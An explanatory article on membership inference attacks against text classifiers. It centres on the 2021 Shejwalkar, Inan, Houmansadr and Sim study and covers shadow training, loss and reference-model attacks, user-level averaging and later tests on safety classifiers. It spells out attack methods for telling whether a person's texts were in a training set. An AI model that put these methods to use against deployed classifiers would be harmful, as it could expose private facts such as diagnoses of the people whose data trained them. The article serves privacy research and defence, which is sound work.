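# Membership inference attacks against text classifiers: the 2021 study by Shejwalkar, Inan, Houmansadr and Sim

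## Membership inference and why text classifiers were tested

*Membership Inference Attacks Against NLP Classification Models* (2021) is a paper by Virat Shejwalkar, Huseyin Inan, Amir Houmansadr and Robert Sim on whether someone who can query a text classifier can tell which texts, or which people's texts, were in its training set. They found that it is significantly easier to tell whether a person's texts were in the set than whether a single text was. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr were at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, and Inan and Sim were at Microsoft Research. The four presented the work at Privacy in Machine Learning, a NeurIPS workshop. NLP stands for natural language processing, the handling of human language by computer.

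Membership inference means deciding from a model's behaviour whether given data was in its training set. The model the attacker queries is called the target model. Texts that were in the training set, and people whose data was in it, are members; others are non-members. In sample-level membership inference, the attacker tries to determine whether one text is a member. In user-level membership inference, the attacker tries to determine whether a person is a member, using texts of theirs that may have been in the training set. In a related problem, user inference, the attacker may have only other texts by the same person, which need not have been in the training set.

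The 2021 study attacked text classifiers built on Transformers and on recurrent neural networks. A recurrent network processes a text word by word and keeps a running summary, while a Transformer relates all the words to one another at once. Both designs can also generate text, and most earlier privacy research on language had dealt with models that do, whereas the models in this study only sorted text into categories.

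### What the attacker sees

A text classifier takes in a piece of text and returns a probability for each possible class. The probabilities add up to 1, and the class with the highest one becomes the predicted label. For example, a classifier that sorts a clinic's patient messages into "urgent" and "routine" might return 0.9 for urgent and 0.1 for routine. This output is effectively a single number, since the second follows from the first. A text generator, by contrast, computes a probability for every word in its vocabulary at every position in the text. Elmahdy, Inan and Sim (2022) point out in *Privacy Leakage in Text Classification* that a classifier is also trained to predict a label rather than the next word, so it is not evident that attacks which recover training data from generators would work on classifiers.

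Learning that a text was in a training set can harm the person who wrote it, even if the attacker already has the text, because it can reveal what that person has in common with the other members. If the clinic treats only people with HIV, an employer who holds a few of someone's messages can learn that person's diagnosis by establishing that the messages were in the training set, even if none of them names the illness. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, make the same point about clinical records. They also distinguish this risk from what people can learn from a model about the general population. A model may reveal a link between a visible trait and a disease, which can then be used to draw conclusions about anyone, including people who never contributed data. No useful model can avoid this. Membership inference concerns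 only the extra risk that people run by letting their data into the training set.

Researchers usually assume black-box access, where the attacker sees the model's outputs, such as class probabilities, but not its parameters. Under the stricter assumption of label-only access, the attacker sees only the predicted class.

Most of the simpler attacks start from the loss, −log p(y | x), which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label y for a text x. A low loss means a confident, correct prediction. Training repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters to lower the loss on the training texts.

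An invented example shows how training can reveal which messages were used. Suppose the clinic's training set contains the message "The new tablets make me dizzy at night", labelled urgent, but not "I nearly fainted after my second dose", which a nurse would also label urgent. Before training, the classifier gives "urgent" a probability of 0.6 for both, a loss of 0.51 using natural logarithms. After training, it gives 0.98 for the first message and 0.80 for the second, so the losses are 0.02 and 0.22. Both losses fall because much of what the classifier learns from one complaint about side effects applies to others. The first falls further because training also fitted the classifier to that exact wording. An attacker who classifies every message with a loss below 0.1 as a member gets both right.

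Real classifiers show the same gap. In *Empirical Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks on NLP Text Classifiers*, Novak and Abusaqer (2026) trained DistilBERT, a small Transformer, to sort sentences by sentiment. Its mean loss was 0.051 on the training sentences and 0.447 on the validation sentences that served as non-members.

However, a plain threshold can mistake easy texts for members. "Please send an ambulance" is so clearly urgent that the classifier may give it 0.99 without having trained on it, and the attacker will wrongly call it a member. Mattern, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2023), in *Membership Inference Attacks against Language Models via Neighbourhood Comparison*, identify such false positives as the weakness of thresholding a model's score alone. One remedy is a reference model, a similar model that the attacker has trained on other texts. If the reference model also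 gives the ambulance message 0.99, the message is just easy to classify. But if it gives the message about dizziness only 0.75, the target's 0.98 suggests that the target trained on that message.

### Measuring an attack

An attack gives each candidate a score, such as the negative of the loss, and labels candidates that score above a threshold as members. The true-positive rate is the share of members that the attack labels as members, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-members that it labels as members. Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

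AUC (area under the curve) summarizes an attack's performance over all thresholds. It equals the probability that the attack scores a random member above a random non-member, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For the DistilBERT model, Novak and Abusaqer measured an AUC of only 0.58, although the mean loss on non-members was almost nine times that on members. This is probably because the model classified about 95% of held-out sentences correctly. Most non-members would then also have a very low loss, and a few confident errors would be enough to raise the mean.

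Researchers also report the true-positive rate at a fixed false-positive rate, for example 5%, because an attacker may care only about the predictions that are nearly certain. Suppose an attack catches 15% of members at that false-positive rate. Among 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, it flags 150 members and 50 non-members, so 75% of its flags are correct. If only 100 of 10,000 candidates are members, the same attack flags 15 members and 495 non-members, so about 3% of its flags are correct. Published tests usually have equal numbers of members and non-members, which makes 50% accuracy the baseline, but a real attacker may face something much closer to the second case.

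### Shadow models, overfitting and differential privacy

Shokri and colleagues gave the subject its standard form with a method called shadow training. The difficulty for an attacker is that nobody supplies examples of how the target model treats members and non-members. The attacker therefore manufactures them:

1. Collect or generate data that resembles the target's training data.
2. Train several shadow models on parts of it, in the same way as the target, or through the same commercial service if its methods are secret.
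3. Query each shadow model with its own training data and with an equal amount of other data, and label the outputs "in" and "out".
4. Train an attack model on these labelled outputs, with a separate one for each class.
5. Query the target with the record in question and pass the output to the attack model.

The attack used between 10 and 100 shadow models, depending on the dataset. On models trained on 10,000 retail purchase records, its median accuracy was 94% for the model built with Google's service and 74% for the one built with Amazon's. When the shadow models were trained on wholly synthetic data, accuracy against the Google model was still 90%. On hospital discharge records from Texas, accuracy was over 70%. The datasets held images, purchases, locations, hospital stays and census entries, and none consisted of text. Salem and colleagues later found that even one shadow model is enough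 for a fairly successful attack, according to *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models* (2020).

In *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (2018), Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues studied what makes such attacks possible, focusing on overfitting, the gap between a model's performance on its training data and on new data. They measured an attacker's advantage as the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. They proved that this advantage equals the gap in accuracy for a crude attack that needs only labels and calls a record a member whenever the model labels it correctly. If a classifier is right on 99% of its training texts and 90% of new ones, this attacker's advantage is 0.09.

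Their stronger attack compares the loss on a record with the average training loss, which developers often publish. It takes one query and no shadow models. On a set of small photographs in 100 classes, 87% of the records it labelled as members were members, compared with more than 99% for shadow training. With ten classes, the figures were 69% and 72 to 74%. Both attacks found nearly all the members. At least on the ten-class set, the loss attack is only slightly less precise and needs far less computation, which explains why so many later studies begin with a loss threshold.

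Overfitting is sufficient for membership inference but not necessary. Yeom and colleagues built a training algorithm that uses a secret key to derive extra examples from each member and adds them to the training data. The resulting model performs almost normally on new data, and anyone with the key can tell which examples were members. This requires a malicious developer, so it is weak evidence of how much an ordinary, well-fitted model leaks. But it shows that a small gap between training and test accuracy does not prove that a model is safe.

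Differential privacy offers a proof of another kind. It is a training guarantee that limits how much one text, or one person's whole data, can change the resulting model. Formally, take two training sets S and S′ that differ in one record, and any set Y of possible models. A training algorithm A satisfies ε-differential privacy if

Pr[A(S) ∈ Y] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(S′) ∈ Y].

A small ε means the two training sets lead to nearly the same distribution of models, so the model gives little evidence of which set the developer used. Yeom and colleagues proved that, for a given ε, an attacker's advantage cannot exceed e^ε − 1, which is about 0.105 at ε = 0.1. From ε ≈ 0.69 upwards, this bound is at least 1, the largest possible advantage, so it no longer limits the attacker.

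Protection against user-level inference depends heavily on what counts as a record. If the guarantee covers single texts and a person contributed 20 of them, the permitted factor for the whole person grows from e^ε to e^(20ε). At ε = 0.1, it rises from about 1.1 to about 7.4. To protect people to the same degree as texts, the definition must let S and S′ differ in everything one person wrote.

### Attacks on language before the 2021 study

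Song and Shmatikov (2018), two of the researchers behind shadow training, soon turned to text in *Auditing Data Provenance in Text-Generation Models*. They presented user-level inference as a way for people to check whether a company had trained a model on their messages. The target models predicted the next word, translated, or produced dialogue. The auditor could see how the model ranked possible words, but not their probabilities. For each user, the method recorded the ranks of the words the user had written, turned them into a histogram, and gave the histogram to a classifier trained using shadow models.

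The AUC was 1 when the training set had a few hundred users and the auditor could see the full ranking. A single query gave an AUC of 0.8 to 0.9 if the auditor chose a passage with relatively rare words. The AUC stayed close to 0.9 when over 4,000 users had contributed to the word-prediction model. None of these models overfitted in the ordinary sense, since accuracy on training and test data differed by around five percentage points or less. Membership was detectable because the models ranked rare words much higher in contexts they had trained on, which hardly affects the top prediction and so hardly affects accuracy. A two-class classifier doesn't produce a long ranking that an auditor could inspect in this way.

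*Membership Inference on Word Embedding and Beyond* (Mahloujifar, Inan and colleagues, 2021) came closer to classification with an attack on word embeddings. A word embedding assigns each word a list of numbers so that words with related meanings lie near each other, and many language models use one as their first layer. Training an embedding on a person's emails moves words that appear side by side in them closer together. The attacker, who has those emails, uses shadow embeddings to find the word pairs whose distance changes most, then checks those pairs in the target embedding. An example in the paper is "remote" and "work", which would lie closer together in an embedding trained on emails from late 2020 than in an older one.

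The same team then used the embedding in a spam classifier and let the attacker see only the classifier's labels. The attacker appends an informative word to a document up to five times and checks whether the label changes between spam and not spam. Words that are close together in the embedding should change the label in similar ways. After training on 500 shadow embeddings and 500 shadow classifiers, the attack reached accuracies of roughly 65 to 90%, compared with 50% for guessing.

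| Sentences in the attacked person's data | Embedding and classifier trained on different emails | Both trained on the same emails |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65% | 77% |
| 100 | 69% | 84% |
| 1,000 | 79% | 91% |

Attack accuracy rises with the amount of text per person in both columns, an early sign that people are easier targets than single texts. But this was a narrow test of classification, because the spam filter was a simple linear model and the first column measures how well the attacker inferred who had contributed to the embedding. The classifier's labelled emails came from a different collection.

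Shejwalkar and colleagues wrote in 2021 that researchers had demonstrated privacy risks for text generation, but that those of text classification, with its "myriad downstream applications", remained "largely unexplored". They presumably chose the word "largely" deliberately, since Inan had worked on the embedding attack. They also described user-level inference as relatively unexplored.

Houmansadr, the third author, works on network security, including tools against internet censorship, and on the privacy of machine learning. Milad Nasr, Reza Shokri and Houmansadr had earlier published *Comprehensive Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning*, a study of white-box attacks, in which the attacker also sees the model's internals. Its full title, given in the bibliography of *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026), indicates that it covered passive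 and active attackers, and both centralised training and federated learning, where participants train a shared model without pooling their data. Houmansadr then worked on defence with Shejwalkar, a doctoral student in Amherst. Their *Membership Privacy for Machine Learning Models through Knowledge Transfer* appeared at the AAAI conference in 2021. Knowledge transfer generally means training one model on the outputs of another, which can avoid training the released model directly on the private records. Shejwalkar's curriculum vitae lists an internship at Microsoft Research with Sim and Inan, from June to August 2021, on privacy leakage from text classifiers. It also lists what is apparently the resulting workshop paper under a different title, *Systematic Privacy Risk Analysis of Natural Language Processing Classification Models*.

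## The 2021 attacks on single texts and on users

The internship led to a short paper, presented as a poster on 14 December 2021 at the NeurIPS workshop *Privacy in Machine Learning*. The workshop had no formal proceedings. It took extended abstracts of at most four pages, excluding references, and reviewers could ignore any supplementary material. Shejwalkar and colleagues reported in the paper that their new user-level attacks outperformed existing ones.

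### Attacking a single text

*Improving Membership Inference Attacks against Classification Models* (Shachor, Razinkov and colleagues, 2023) describes the 2021 attacks as mostly threshold-based. To attack a single text this way, the attacker computes a feature such as the loss from the target model's class probabilities and compares it with a threshold.

According to one reader's published notes on the paper, the features were loss, confidence and rank. Confidence can mean either the probability of the correct label or the highest probability of any class. Rank is the position of the correct label when the classes are sorted by probability. Suppose the clinic's classifier gave a message probabilities of 0.70 for urgent, 0.15 for routine, 0.10 for billing and 0.05 for complaint. If the correct label is urgent, the loss is 0.36 and the rank is 1. If it is billing, the loss is 2.30 and the rank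 is 3.

For a single text, the loss and the probability of the correct label are interchangeable, because each can be computed from the other. They can give different results when an attacker averages over several texts. If the probability of one text's correct label drops from 0.02 to 0.001, the average probability barely changes, but that text's loss rises by about 3. The rank of the correct label carries less information than either. In a two-class model it only shows whether the prediction was right, while with 100 classes it also distinguishes near misses from bad errors.

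Shachor and colleagues cite the 2021 paper for one more feature, modified entropy. Ordinary entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the classes, so it is low for any confident prediction, including a wrong one. The modified version takes account of the correct label y:

M = −(1 − p_y) log p_y − Σ_{i≠y} p_i log(1 − p_i),

where p_i is the probability of class i. If a two-class model gives 0.98 to the correct class, M is 0.0008. If it gives 0.98 to the wrong class, M is 7.7. The ordinary entropy is 0.098 in both cases. With two classes, however, M is just 2(1 − p_y) times the loss, and it sorts texts in exactly the same order as the loss does. It can only help with three or more classes. The choice of feature may not matter much anyway: when Shachor and colleagues varied the features in their own attacks on classifiers, the success rate hardly changed.

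### Setting the threshold

The threshold is harder to choose than the feature, because the attacker doesn't know which texts are members. If the developer has published the average training loss, the attacker can use that as the threshold, as Yeom and colleagues did. Otherwise the attacker can train a shadow model and measure its losses on texts outside its training set. To get a false-positive rate of 5%, the attacker sets the threshold at the 50th lowest of 1,000 such losses. This threshold will give roughly the same rate on the target model if the two models are similar. The attacker can also set a separate threshold for each class, which helps when some classes are much easier to predict than others.

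A developer testing a model before release does not have this difficulty, because they know the real training texts and can compare them directly with held-out ones. Shachor and colleagues call this audit mode. Academic tests often use the same knowledge. Novak and Abusaqer tried every loss threshold on their DistilBERT model and reported the best, which classified 57% of texts correctly when half were members. A real attacker using a loss threshold would have to guess the best one to match this figure, so 57% is the highest accuracy the attack could reach on those texts.

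### From texts to a person

Kandpal, Pillutla and colleagues (2024) write in *User Inference Attacks on Large Language Models* that the 2021 paper approached user-level inference "via reduction to membership inference", meaning that the attacker tests whether a person's texts were used in training by running membership inference attacks on those texts. They also group the paper with work in which the attacker has the user's exact training texts.

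That is a demanding requirement, and the attacker also needs each text's correct label to compute a loss. On a public forum, the label may be easy to find, since anyone can see which section a post appeared in. At the clinic, a nurse assigned the labels, so an outsider would have to guess them. The attacker must also see the model's probabilities and have similar data from other people to train a shadow model or set a threshold.

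The reader's notes list three kinds of user-level attack.

In the threshold attack on users, the attacker computes a feature for each of the person's texts and compares the average with a threshold. The single-text attack works the same way but uses the value for one text instead of an average.

**A trained classifier.** The attacker summarises the features of each person's texts and trains a model to tell member users from non-member users, presumably with examples from shadow models. This attack model can detect patterns that an average hides. Suppose one person's 25 texts all have a loss of 0.6, while another person has 20 texts at 0.05 and five at 2.8. Both average 0.6, but the second pattern may be more typical of a member whose texts the target model has partly memorised. However, the attack model has fewer examples to learn from because each person is a single example, and a collection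 of 10,000 texts with 25 per person contains only 400 people.

**Combined decisions.** The attacker first decides whether each text is a member, then combines the answers into a decision about the person. This works with any single-text attack, even one that returns only yes or no. A majority vote is a natural way to combine the answers.

### What averaging adds

A calculation with invented numbers, not taken from the 2021 experiments, shows how a weak attack on texts can become a strong attack on people. Suppose there are equally many members and non-members, and the mean loss is 0.5 for members' texts and 0.7 for non-members' texts. The losses in both groups are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.8.

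The best threshold is 0.6, halfway between the means and only 0.1 from each. The loss of a single text has a standard deviation of 0.8, so the attack on one text is right only about 55% of the time. The average loss of n independent texts has a standard deviation of 0.8/√n, which is 0.16 for 25 texts, so the same gap of 0.1 is much easier to detect. The share of correct decisions is Φ(0.125√n), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

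| Texts averaged | Correct decisions | AUC | Members caught at a 5% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 0.57 | 8% |
| 25 | 73% | 0.81 | 35% |
| 100 | 89% | 0.96 | 80% |

The AUC for one text is close to the 0.58 that Novak and Abusaqer measured on DistilBERT, so the assumed leak is not unrealistically large. The normal distributions are less realistic, because they put about a fifth to a quarter of the losses below zero, and a loss can't be negative. Real losses tend to cluster near zero, with a long tail of high losses. A normal curve approximates averages over many texts better than it does the losses of single texts.

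A majority vote over 25 texts is right about 69% of the time, compared with 73% for averaging their losses. The vote loses information because it treats a loss of 0.59 the same as a loss of 0.01, and it needs about 39 texts to match the average of 25. But a vote is safer when a few texts have extreme losses. If the model gives one text's correct label a probability of only 0.4%, that text's loss is 5.5. Replacing a typical member text with this one raises the average loss of 25 texts by 0.2, which is the whole gap between members and non-members. In a vote, it counts as only one vote against membership.

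Classifying a user as a member whenever at least one of their texts is flagged works badly. If the threshold wrongly flags 5% of non-member texts, 72% of non-members and 88% of members with 25 texts each would have at least one text flagged. The decisions would be right only about 58% of the time.

**The threshold matters more for users than for single texts.** Suppose the attacker knows only the average training loss, 0.5, and uses it as the threshold. Accuracy on single texts barely changes and is still about 55%. But an attack that averages the losses of a user's texts misses half of the members, however many texts the attacker holds, because a member's average is as likely to fall above 0.5 as below it. With 100 texts, accuracy drops from 89% to about 75%.

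**Texts by one person are not independent.** Someone who writes in an unusual dialect may get high losses on everything, whether or not the model trained on it. If the losses of any two texts by the same person have correlation ρ, n texts are equivalent to only n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. At ρ = 0.1, 25 texts are equivalent to about seven, and an attack that averages their losses is right about 63% of the time. Adding more texts can never make them equivalent to more than ten, which limits accuracy to about 65%. The attack by Kandpal and colleagues also treats a person's texts as independent, though they mention email threads as a case where this may be wrong.

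Similarity between texts can also help the attacker. When a model trains on many similar texts by one person, each text may lower the model's loss on the others, which widens the gap between members and non-members. The calculation leaves this out because it fixes the gap at 0.2. Which effect is larger depends on the data and the model.

Having the exact training texts matters a great deal to the attacker, because extra texts can make the attack less accurate. Suppose the attacker holds 100 independent texts by a member, but the developer trained on only 50 of them. If the other 50 behave like non-members' texts, the gap between the averages shrinks to 0.1, and accuracy falls from 89% to 73%, even with a new threshold of 0.65. An attacker who had only the 50 training texts would be right 81% of the time.

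### The experiments and their results

Novak and Abusaqer write that the experiments used classification tasks based on Reddit and Amazon, with texts grouped by user. According to the reader's notes, the Amazon texts were reviews and the models included BERT, a widely used Transformer.

A later study by Elmahdy and colleagues, which shares two authors with the 2021 paper, shows what a Reddit task can look like. They fine-tuned BERT, an already trained model, by training it further on 10,000 posts from the 100 largest subreddits (the site's topic forums) to predict which subreddit a post came from. The model classified 48% of the training posts and 43% of new posts correctly. Yeom and colleagues' result implies that an attacker who calls every correctly classified post a member would be right about 52% of the time on equal numbers of members and non-members. The set-up in the 2021 experiments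 may have been different.

Shejwalkar and colleagues found user-level inference to be "significantly stronger" than sample-level inference. Others in the field would have expected this, since researchers usually consider the sample-level problem harder, according to Shachor and colleagues. The size of the difference is less certain. In the reader's notes, user-level attacks are "up to 25%" more accurate, which could mean percentage points or a relative increase. If a sample-level attack were right 60% of the time, the user-level attack would be right 85% of the time in the first case and 75% in the second. "Up to" also means that 25% was the largest improvement, not a typical one.

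The illustrative calculation is consistent with either reading. Averaging about 15 independent texts raises 55% by a relative 25%, and averaging about 45 raises it by 25 percentage points. A difference of this size could therefore come from combining weak evidence, even if training on a person's texts revealed no more than each text does separately.

Shejwalkar and colleagues also varied several properties of the data and the models. Novak and Abusaqer report that vulnerability depended partly on how much data each user had. This may be because the attacker can average over more texts, or because a person with more texts makes up a larger share of the training set, so the model may fit that person's writing more closely. An experimenter could separate these effects by varying how many of a person's texts go into training while always giving the attacker the same number.

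The reader's notes list four other factors that increased the risk, without giving the size of any effect:

- **More classes.** With more classes, the model's output contains more information, and there are fewer training texts per class if the total stays the same. Yeom and colleagues' loss attack on photographs was likewise more precise with 100 classes than with ten, though they used different datasets for the two.
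- **A larger vocabulary.** Rare words make a text more distinctive and may give the model something to memorise. Song and Shmatikov had already found that rare words gave away membership in text generators.
- **Longer texts.** A longer text has more features that set it apart from others. It is also likely to contain more rare words, so this effect may overlap with that of vocabulary.
- **A user's spread over several classes.** Texts on different topics may have less closely correlated losses, which would make averaging more effective. In the illustrative calculation, lowering the correlation from 0.1 to 0.02 raises accuracy with 25 texts from 63% to about 70%.

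These explanations are plausible, but other causes could produce the same patterns. For example, a task with more classes is usually also harder, and harder tasks tend to widen the gap between training and test accuracy.

### Comparing people with texts

An attack on a user draws on many texts, so it has more evidence than an attack on a single text. The comparison is still useful in practice, because an attacker who has someone's posts will normally use all of them. If a company tests its classifier only on single texts, finds an AUC of 0.57 and concludes that its users are safe, it could be badly wrong about the people who wrote a lot.

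But the comparison alone can't show that the model has learned something about a person beyond the individual texts. One test would be to build artificial users by bundling texts from different people, with each bundle either wholly inside or wholly outside the training set. If real users were easier to identify than bundles of the same size, the model would be responding to what one person's texts have in common. Otherwise, averaging could account for the whole advantage.

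The assumption about exact training texts also limits the result. It fits a person checking whether a company trained on their posts, or an attacker who has copied the same public forum as the developer. It fits the employer in the clinic example only if the clinic used the few messages the employer holds. An employer with other messages by the same person would have to rely on similarities in style or subject, and the attack's success on exact texts does not measure how well that would work.

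## Later tests of leakage from text classifiers

In May 2026, researchers reported membership inference attacks on safety classifiers, the models that screen conversations with a chatbot for harmful requests or for signs that a user is in distress. Developers train some of these on discussions of self-harm and mental illness, so membership can reveal as much as it does in the clinic example. The researchers fine-tuned three Llama models and one Gemma model, with 1 to 12 billion parameters, to sort texts into two classes. Their strongest attack gives a text x with label y the score

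log f_target(x)_y − log f_ref(x)_y,

where the two terms are the log probabilities that the target and a reference model give to that label. Subtracting the second term corrects for texts that any model would find easy.

The new step was to attack only texts near the decision boundary, whose correct label gets a low probability. Suppose a nurse at the clinic labelled the message "I've felt a bit off since Tuesday" urgent. A reference model gives that label 0.30 and the target gives it 0.80, so the score is 0.98. Little in the other messages would lead a model to call this one urgent, so the target's confidence probably comes from having trained on it. For "Please send an ambulance", the probabilities might be 0.99 and 0.998, and the score only 0.008.

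### What the attacks on safety classifiers found

The attacks' success depended heavily on how the researchers trained the target model. With LoRA, a method that freezes the original model and trains a small set of added parameters, a plain loss attack did little or no better than guessing, with AUCs of 0.50 to 0.52. Using a reference model raised the AUCs to between 0.53 and 0.66. When the researchers trained all the parameters on short single messages, the reference-model attack identified 33 to 49% of members at a 5% false-positive rate.

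In a separate test, the classifier had to recognise Reddit posts from a depression forum. Selecting texts near the boundary raised the AUC from 0.61 to 0.87 for the smaller of two Llama models and from 0.65 to 0.87 for the larger. Types of harmful content that call for subjective judgement, such as controversial topics and hate speech, tended to leak more than financial crime or drug abuse.

With full fine-tuning, the AUC was close to 0.5 for three of the four models on long exchanges averaging about 2,800 tokens (words or parts of words), and much higher on messages averaging 16 tokens. This conflicts with the 2021 finding that longer texts increase the risk, although the two kinds of text came from different sources and the classifiers had different tasks.

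The researchers' main result is that an attacker can identify 19% of the conversations used to train a distress classifier at a 5% false-positive rate, 3.5 times as many as with existing attacks alone. It is unclear which conversations the 19% refers to. In the detailed results for the same data, the reference-model attack on one of the Llama models scores 18.9% without any selection, and that figure covers ordinary conversations as well as distressed ones. If the 19% comes from selected texts, the group is very small, because the protocol picked 20 texts per label. A 5% false-positive rate may then mean that the attack mistook one or two non-members for members.

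Selection also makes it harder for the attacker to supply the right label. The score requires the label that the developer used, and an outsider is most likely to get that label wrong when the text is ambiguous. With two classes, a wrong label turns a member's high score into a low one.

The experiment's design may also overstate the attack's success. The researchers trained two classifiers on separate sets of texts, and each set supplied members for one classifier and non-members for the other. If one classifier also served as the reference for attacking the other, it had trained on the non-members. Suppose training on a text raises the probability of its label from 0.6 to 0.8. A member then scores 0.29 and a non-member −0.29, while a text that neither model trained on scores 0. The gap between members and non-members would be only half as large for an attacker whose reference model had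 not trained on the non-members.

As a defence, the researchers added random noise to the classifier's raw scores, called logits, before converting them to probabilities. A little noise lowered the AUC by 2 to 5 percentage points and reduced accuracy by less than one point. With more noise, the AUC for one Llama model fell from 0.87 to 0.70. But an attacker who can submit the same text repeatedly can average the noise away, unless the service limits queries or always returns the same noisy answer to the same text. Averaging the answers to fifty queries shrinks the noise by a factor of about seven.

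Filtering out the vulnerable texts before training looks harder, because the researchers found no sign that these texts differ from others in the models' internal representations. How developers handle scarce data may matter more. Including each training text two or four times, as developers might when they have few examples, raised the AUC near the boundary by 0.11 or 0.14. Adding paraphrases instead lowered it by 0.08 or 0.10 and still improved accuracy compared with training on the original texts alone.

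### Differences between datasets that look like membership

Novak and Abusaqer trained their DistilBERT model on SST-2, a standard dataset of text from film reviews. They ran the same loss attack on logistic regression, a much simpler model that adds up weights for words and word pairs. The attack's AUC was 0.5615 against logistic regression and 0.5800 against DistilBERT. But at the best threshold for each model, the attacker's advantage was larger against logistic regression (0.17) than against DistilBERT (0.14), so which model leaks more depends on the measure.

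Part of this signal may have nothing to do with membership, because the members came from the official training split of SST-2 and the non-members from its official validation split. Novak and Abusaqer also held out a fifth of the training split from the training of both models and recorded the mean loss on all three sets.

| Texts | Logistic regression | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Used for training | 0.3105 | 0.0510 |
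| Held out from the training split | 0.3501 | 0.2341 |
| Validation split, used as non-members | 0.4553 | 0.4471 |

The gap in loss between the two held-out sets makes up 73% of the total gap between members and non-members for logistic regression, and 54% for DistilBERT. If membership were the only difference, the two held-out sets would have about the same loss. A likely reason for the gap between them is that the training split of SST-2 consists largely of phrases cut from sentences, while the validation split contains whole sentences.

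The texts held out from the training split are also an imperfect comparison, because phrases from one sentence overlap. The model may have trained on part of a held-out phrase, which would lower its loss. The real effect of membership on the mean loss probably lies between the estimates from the two comparisons. Running the attack on the two held-out sets would be a simple check. Neither contains members, so an AUC clearly above 0.5 would have to come from the difference between the datasets. Researchers have run into the same problem in tests of large language models.

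Training DistilBERT for two epochs (passes through the data) instead of three lowered the AUC from 0.5800 to 0.5654, while accuracy stayed at about 94.7%. The drop in AUC is weak evidence by itself because the validation split has only 872 sentences, which gives each AUC a standard error of about 0.014, although testing both versions on the same texts cancels some of this error. The change in loss is more convincing, as the gap between the training texts and those held out from the same split shrank by a third, from 0.183 to 0.123. Stronger regularisation, which penalises large weights, also reduced the AUC for logistic regression, from 0.5615 to 0.5385, but accuracy fell by almost two percentage points.

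### Choosing the best of many attacks

In 2023, Shachor and colleagues reported that many small attack models work better than a single large one. They divided members and non-members into subsets of 50 and paired each subset of members with one of non-members. They split each pair in half, trained attack models on one half and scored them on the other. For each pair they tried ten types of attack model, three ways of scaling the inputs, different sets of features and five random splits, and kept the best-scoring attack.

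For models without a privacy defence, the AUC and accuracy rose by 4 to 11 percentage points. The largest gain was on a classifier trained with differential privacy at ε = 2, where the AUC rose from 0.53 to 0.67. This is consistent with the privacy guarantee, which permits an AUC of up to about 0.88.

But choosing the best of many scores on so few texts could alone produce a gain like this. Each score rested on about 25 members and 25 non-members. Random guessing on a test of this size gives an average AUC of 0.5, with a standard deviation of about 0.08, and the best of 30 independent random attacks would average 0.67. The single-model baseline was scored on about 500 members and 500 non-members, for which the standard deviation is only 0.018 and the best of 30 would average 0.54.

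These two figures are very close to the reported 0.67 and 0.53. The match is partly luck, since 30 is an illustrative number and attacks on the same texts are not independent. Still, the gain was largest on the model that should leak least, which is suspicious. Scoring each chosen attack on a third set of texts, not used to choose it, would show how much of the gain is real.

### Classifiers that model the text itself

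Most text classifiers are discriminative, meaning they learn only the probability of a label given the text, P(y | x). A generative classifier also learns how probable the text is. One common type takes the label first, as in "Urgent: The new tablets make me dizzy at night", and computes the probability of the words that follow. To classify a message, it does this for each label and picks the one with the highest combined probability of label and text, P(x, y).

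Makroo, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Cost of Modeling p(x)*, compared these designs on public datasets for tasks such as sentiment and topic classification. Besides word-by-word generators, they tested diffusion models, which learn to restore words that noise has removed from text, and masked language models, which learn to fill in hidden words. The table gives the mean AUC for two attacks that use the classifier's probabilities and the correct label.

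| Classifier | Loss threshold | Trained attack model |
|---|---|---|
| Discriminative | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Generative, word by word | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Generative, diffusion | 0.65 | 0.76 |
| Masked language model | 0.55 | 0.56 |

Makroo and colleagues explain the difference with a bound on the attacker's advantage:

advantage ≤ TV(P_X, Q_X) + E[TV(P_Y|X, Q_Y|X)].

The target model learns the distribution P, and a shadow model learns the distribution Q. TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The first term covers what the target has learned about the texts, and the second covers what it has learned about the labels given the texts. A discriminative classifier does not model the texts, so only the second term can contribute to its leakage.

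The first term matters most when a service returns logits. Suppose a generative classifier gives one message log probabilities of −40 with the label urgent and −44 with routine, and gives another message of the same length −55 and −59. The probability of urgent is 0.982 for both messages, because it depends only on the difference between the two logits, which is 4 in each case. The logits also show that the model assigns the first message a much higher probability than the second, which is a sign of membership. In the experiments, attacks using logits did better than attacks using probabilities.

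The conversion removes this information about the text, so the probabilities in the table must have another explanation. A generative model likely memorises a message together with its label. After training on the message about dizziness with the label "Urgent", the model may assign those words a much higher probability after "Urgent" than after "Routine", which makes its prediction extremely confident.

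Putting the label at the end avoids much of this, because the model can then read the message once and return only the probability of each label. With these outputs, the trained attack model's AUC was 0.55. The AUC was 0.95 when the same classifier instead scored the message with every label in turn. The classifier had memorised just as much in both cases, but the label probabilities alone revealed much less.

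Makroo and colleagues trained every model from scratch to keep earlier training from affecting the comparison. Most developers start from a pretrained model, so the gap between designs may be larger or smaller in practice. The trained attack model also learned from examples whose membership was known. An outsider would need shadow models to imitate this.

### Recovering missing words

In an earlier follow-up to the 2021 paper, published in 2022, Elmahdy and colleagues tried to extract training text from their subreddit classifier. They planted a sequence of ten random words in the training data and labelled it with the rarest subreddit. An attacker who knew the first nine words and the label tried every word in the vocabulary as the tenth, and ranked the words by the probability the classifier then gave the label.

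After 100 repetitions of the sequence, the attack recovered the last word in nine of ten runs. It recovered the last two words in three runs and the last three words in none. With ten repetitions, it recovered the last word in one run.

"Recovered" here means that the right word was among the attacker's top 100 guesses. Random guessing would achieve this 0.6% of the time, so the classifier had clearly memorised something, but the attacker would still not know which of the 100 words was correct. The attack also relied on altered copies of the sequence, with different endings, in all the other subreddits. Without them, the first nine words made the classifier confident, the last word hardly changed its output, and the attack succeeded in only one run out of ten even after 100 repetitions. One hundred repetitions also make up about 1% of the training set, so the experiment is weak evidence that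 an attacker could extract a sentence someone posted once.

### How much of a threat the attacks pose

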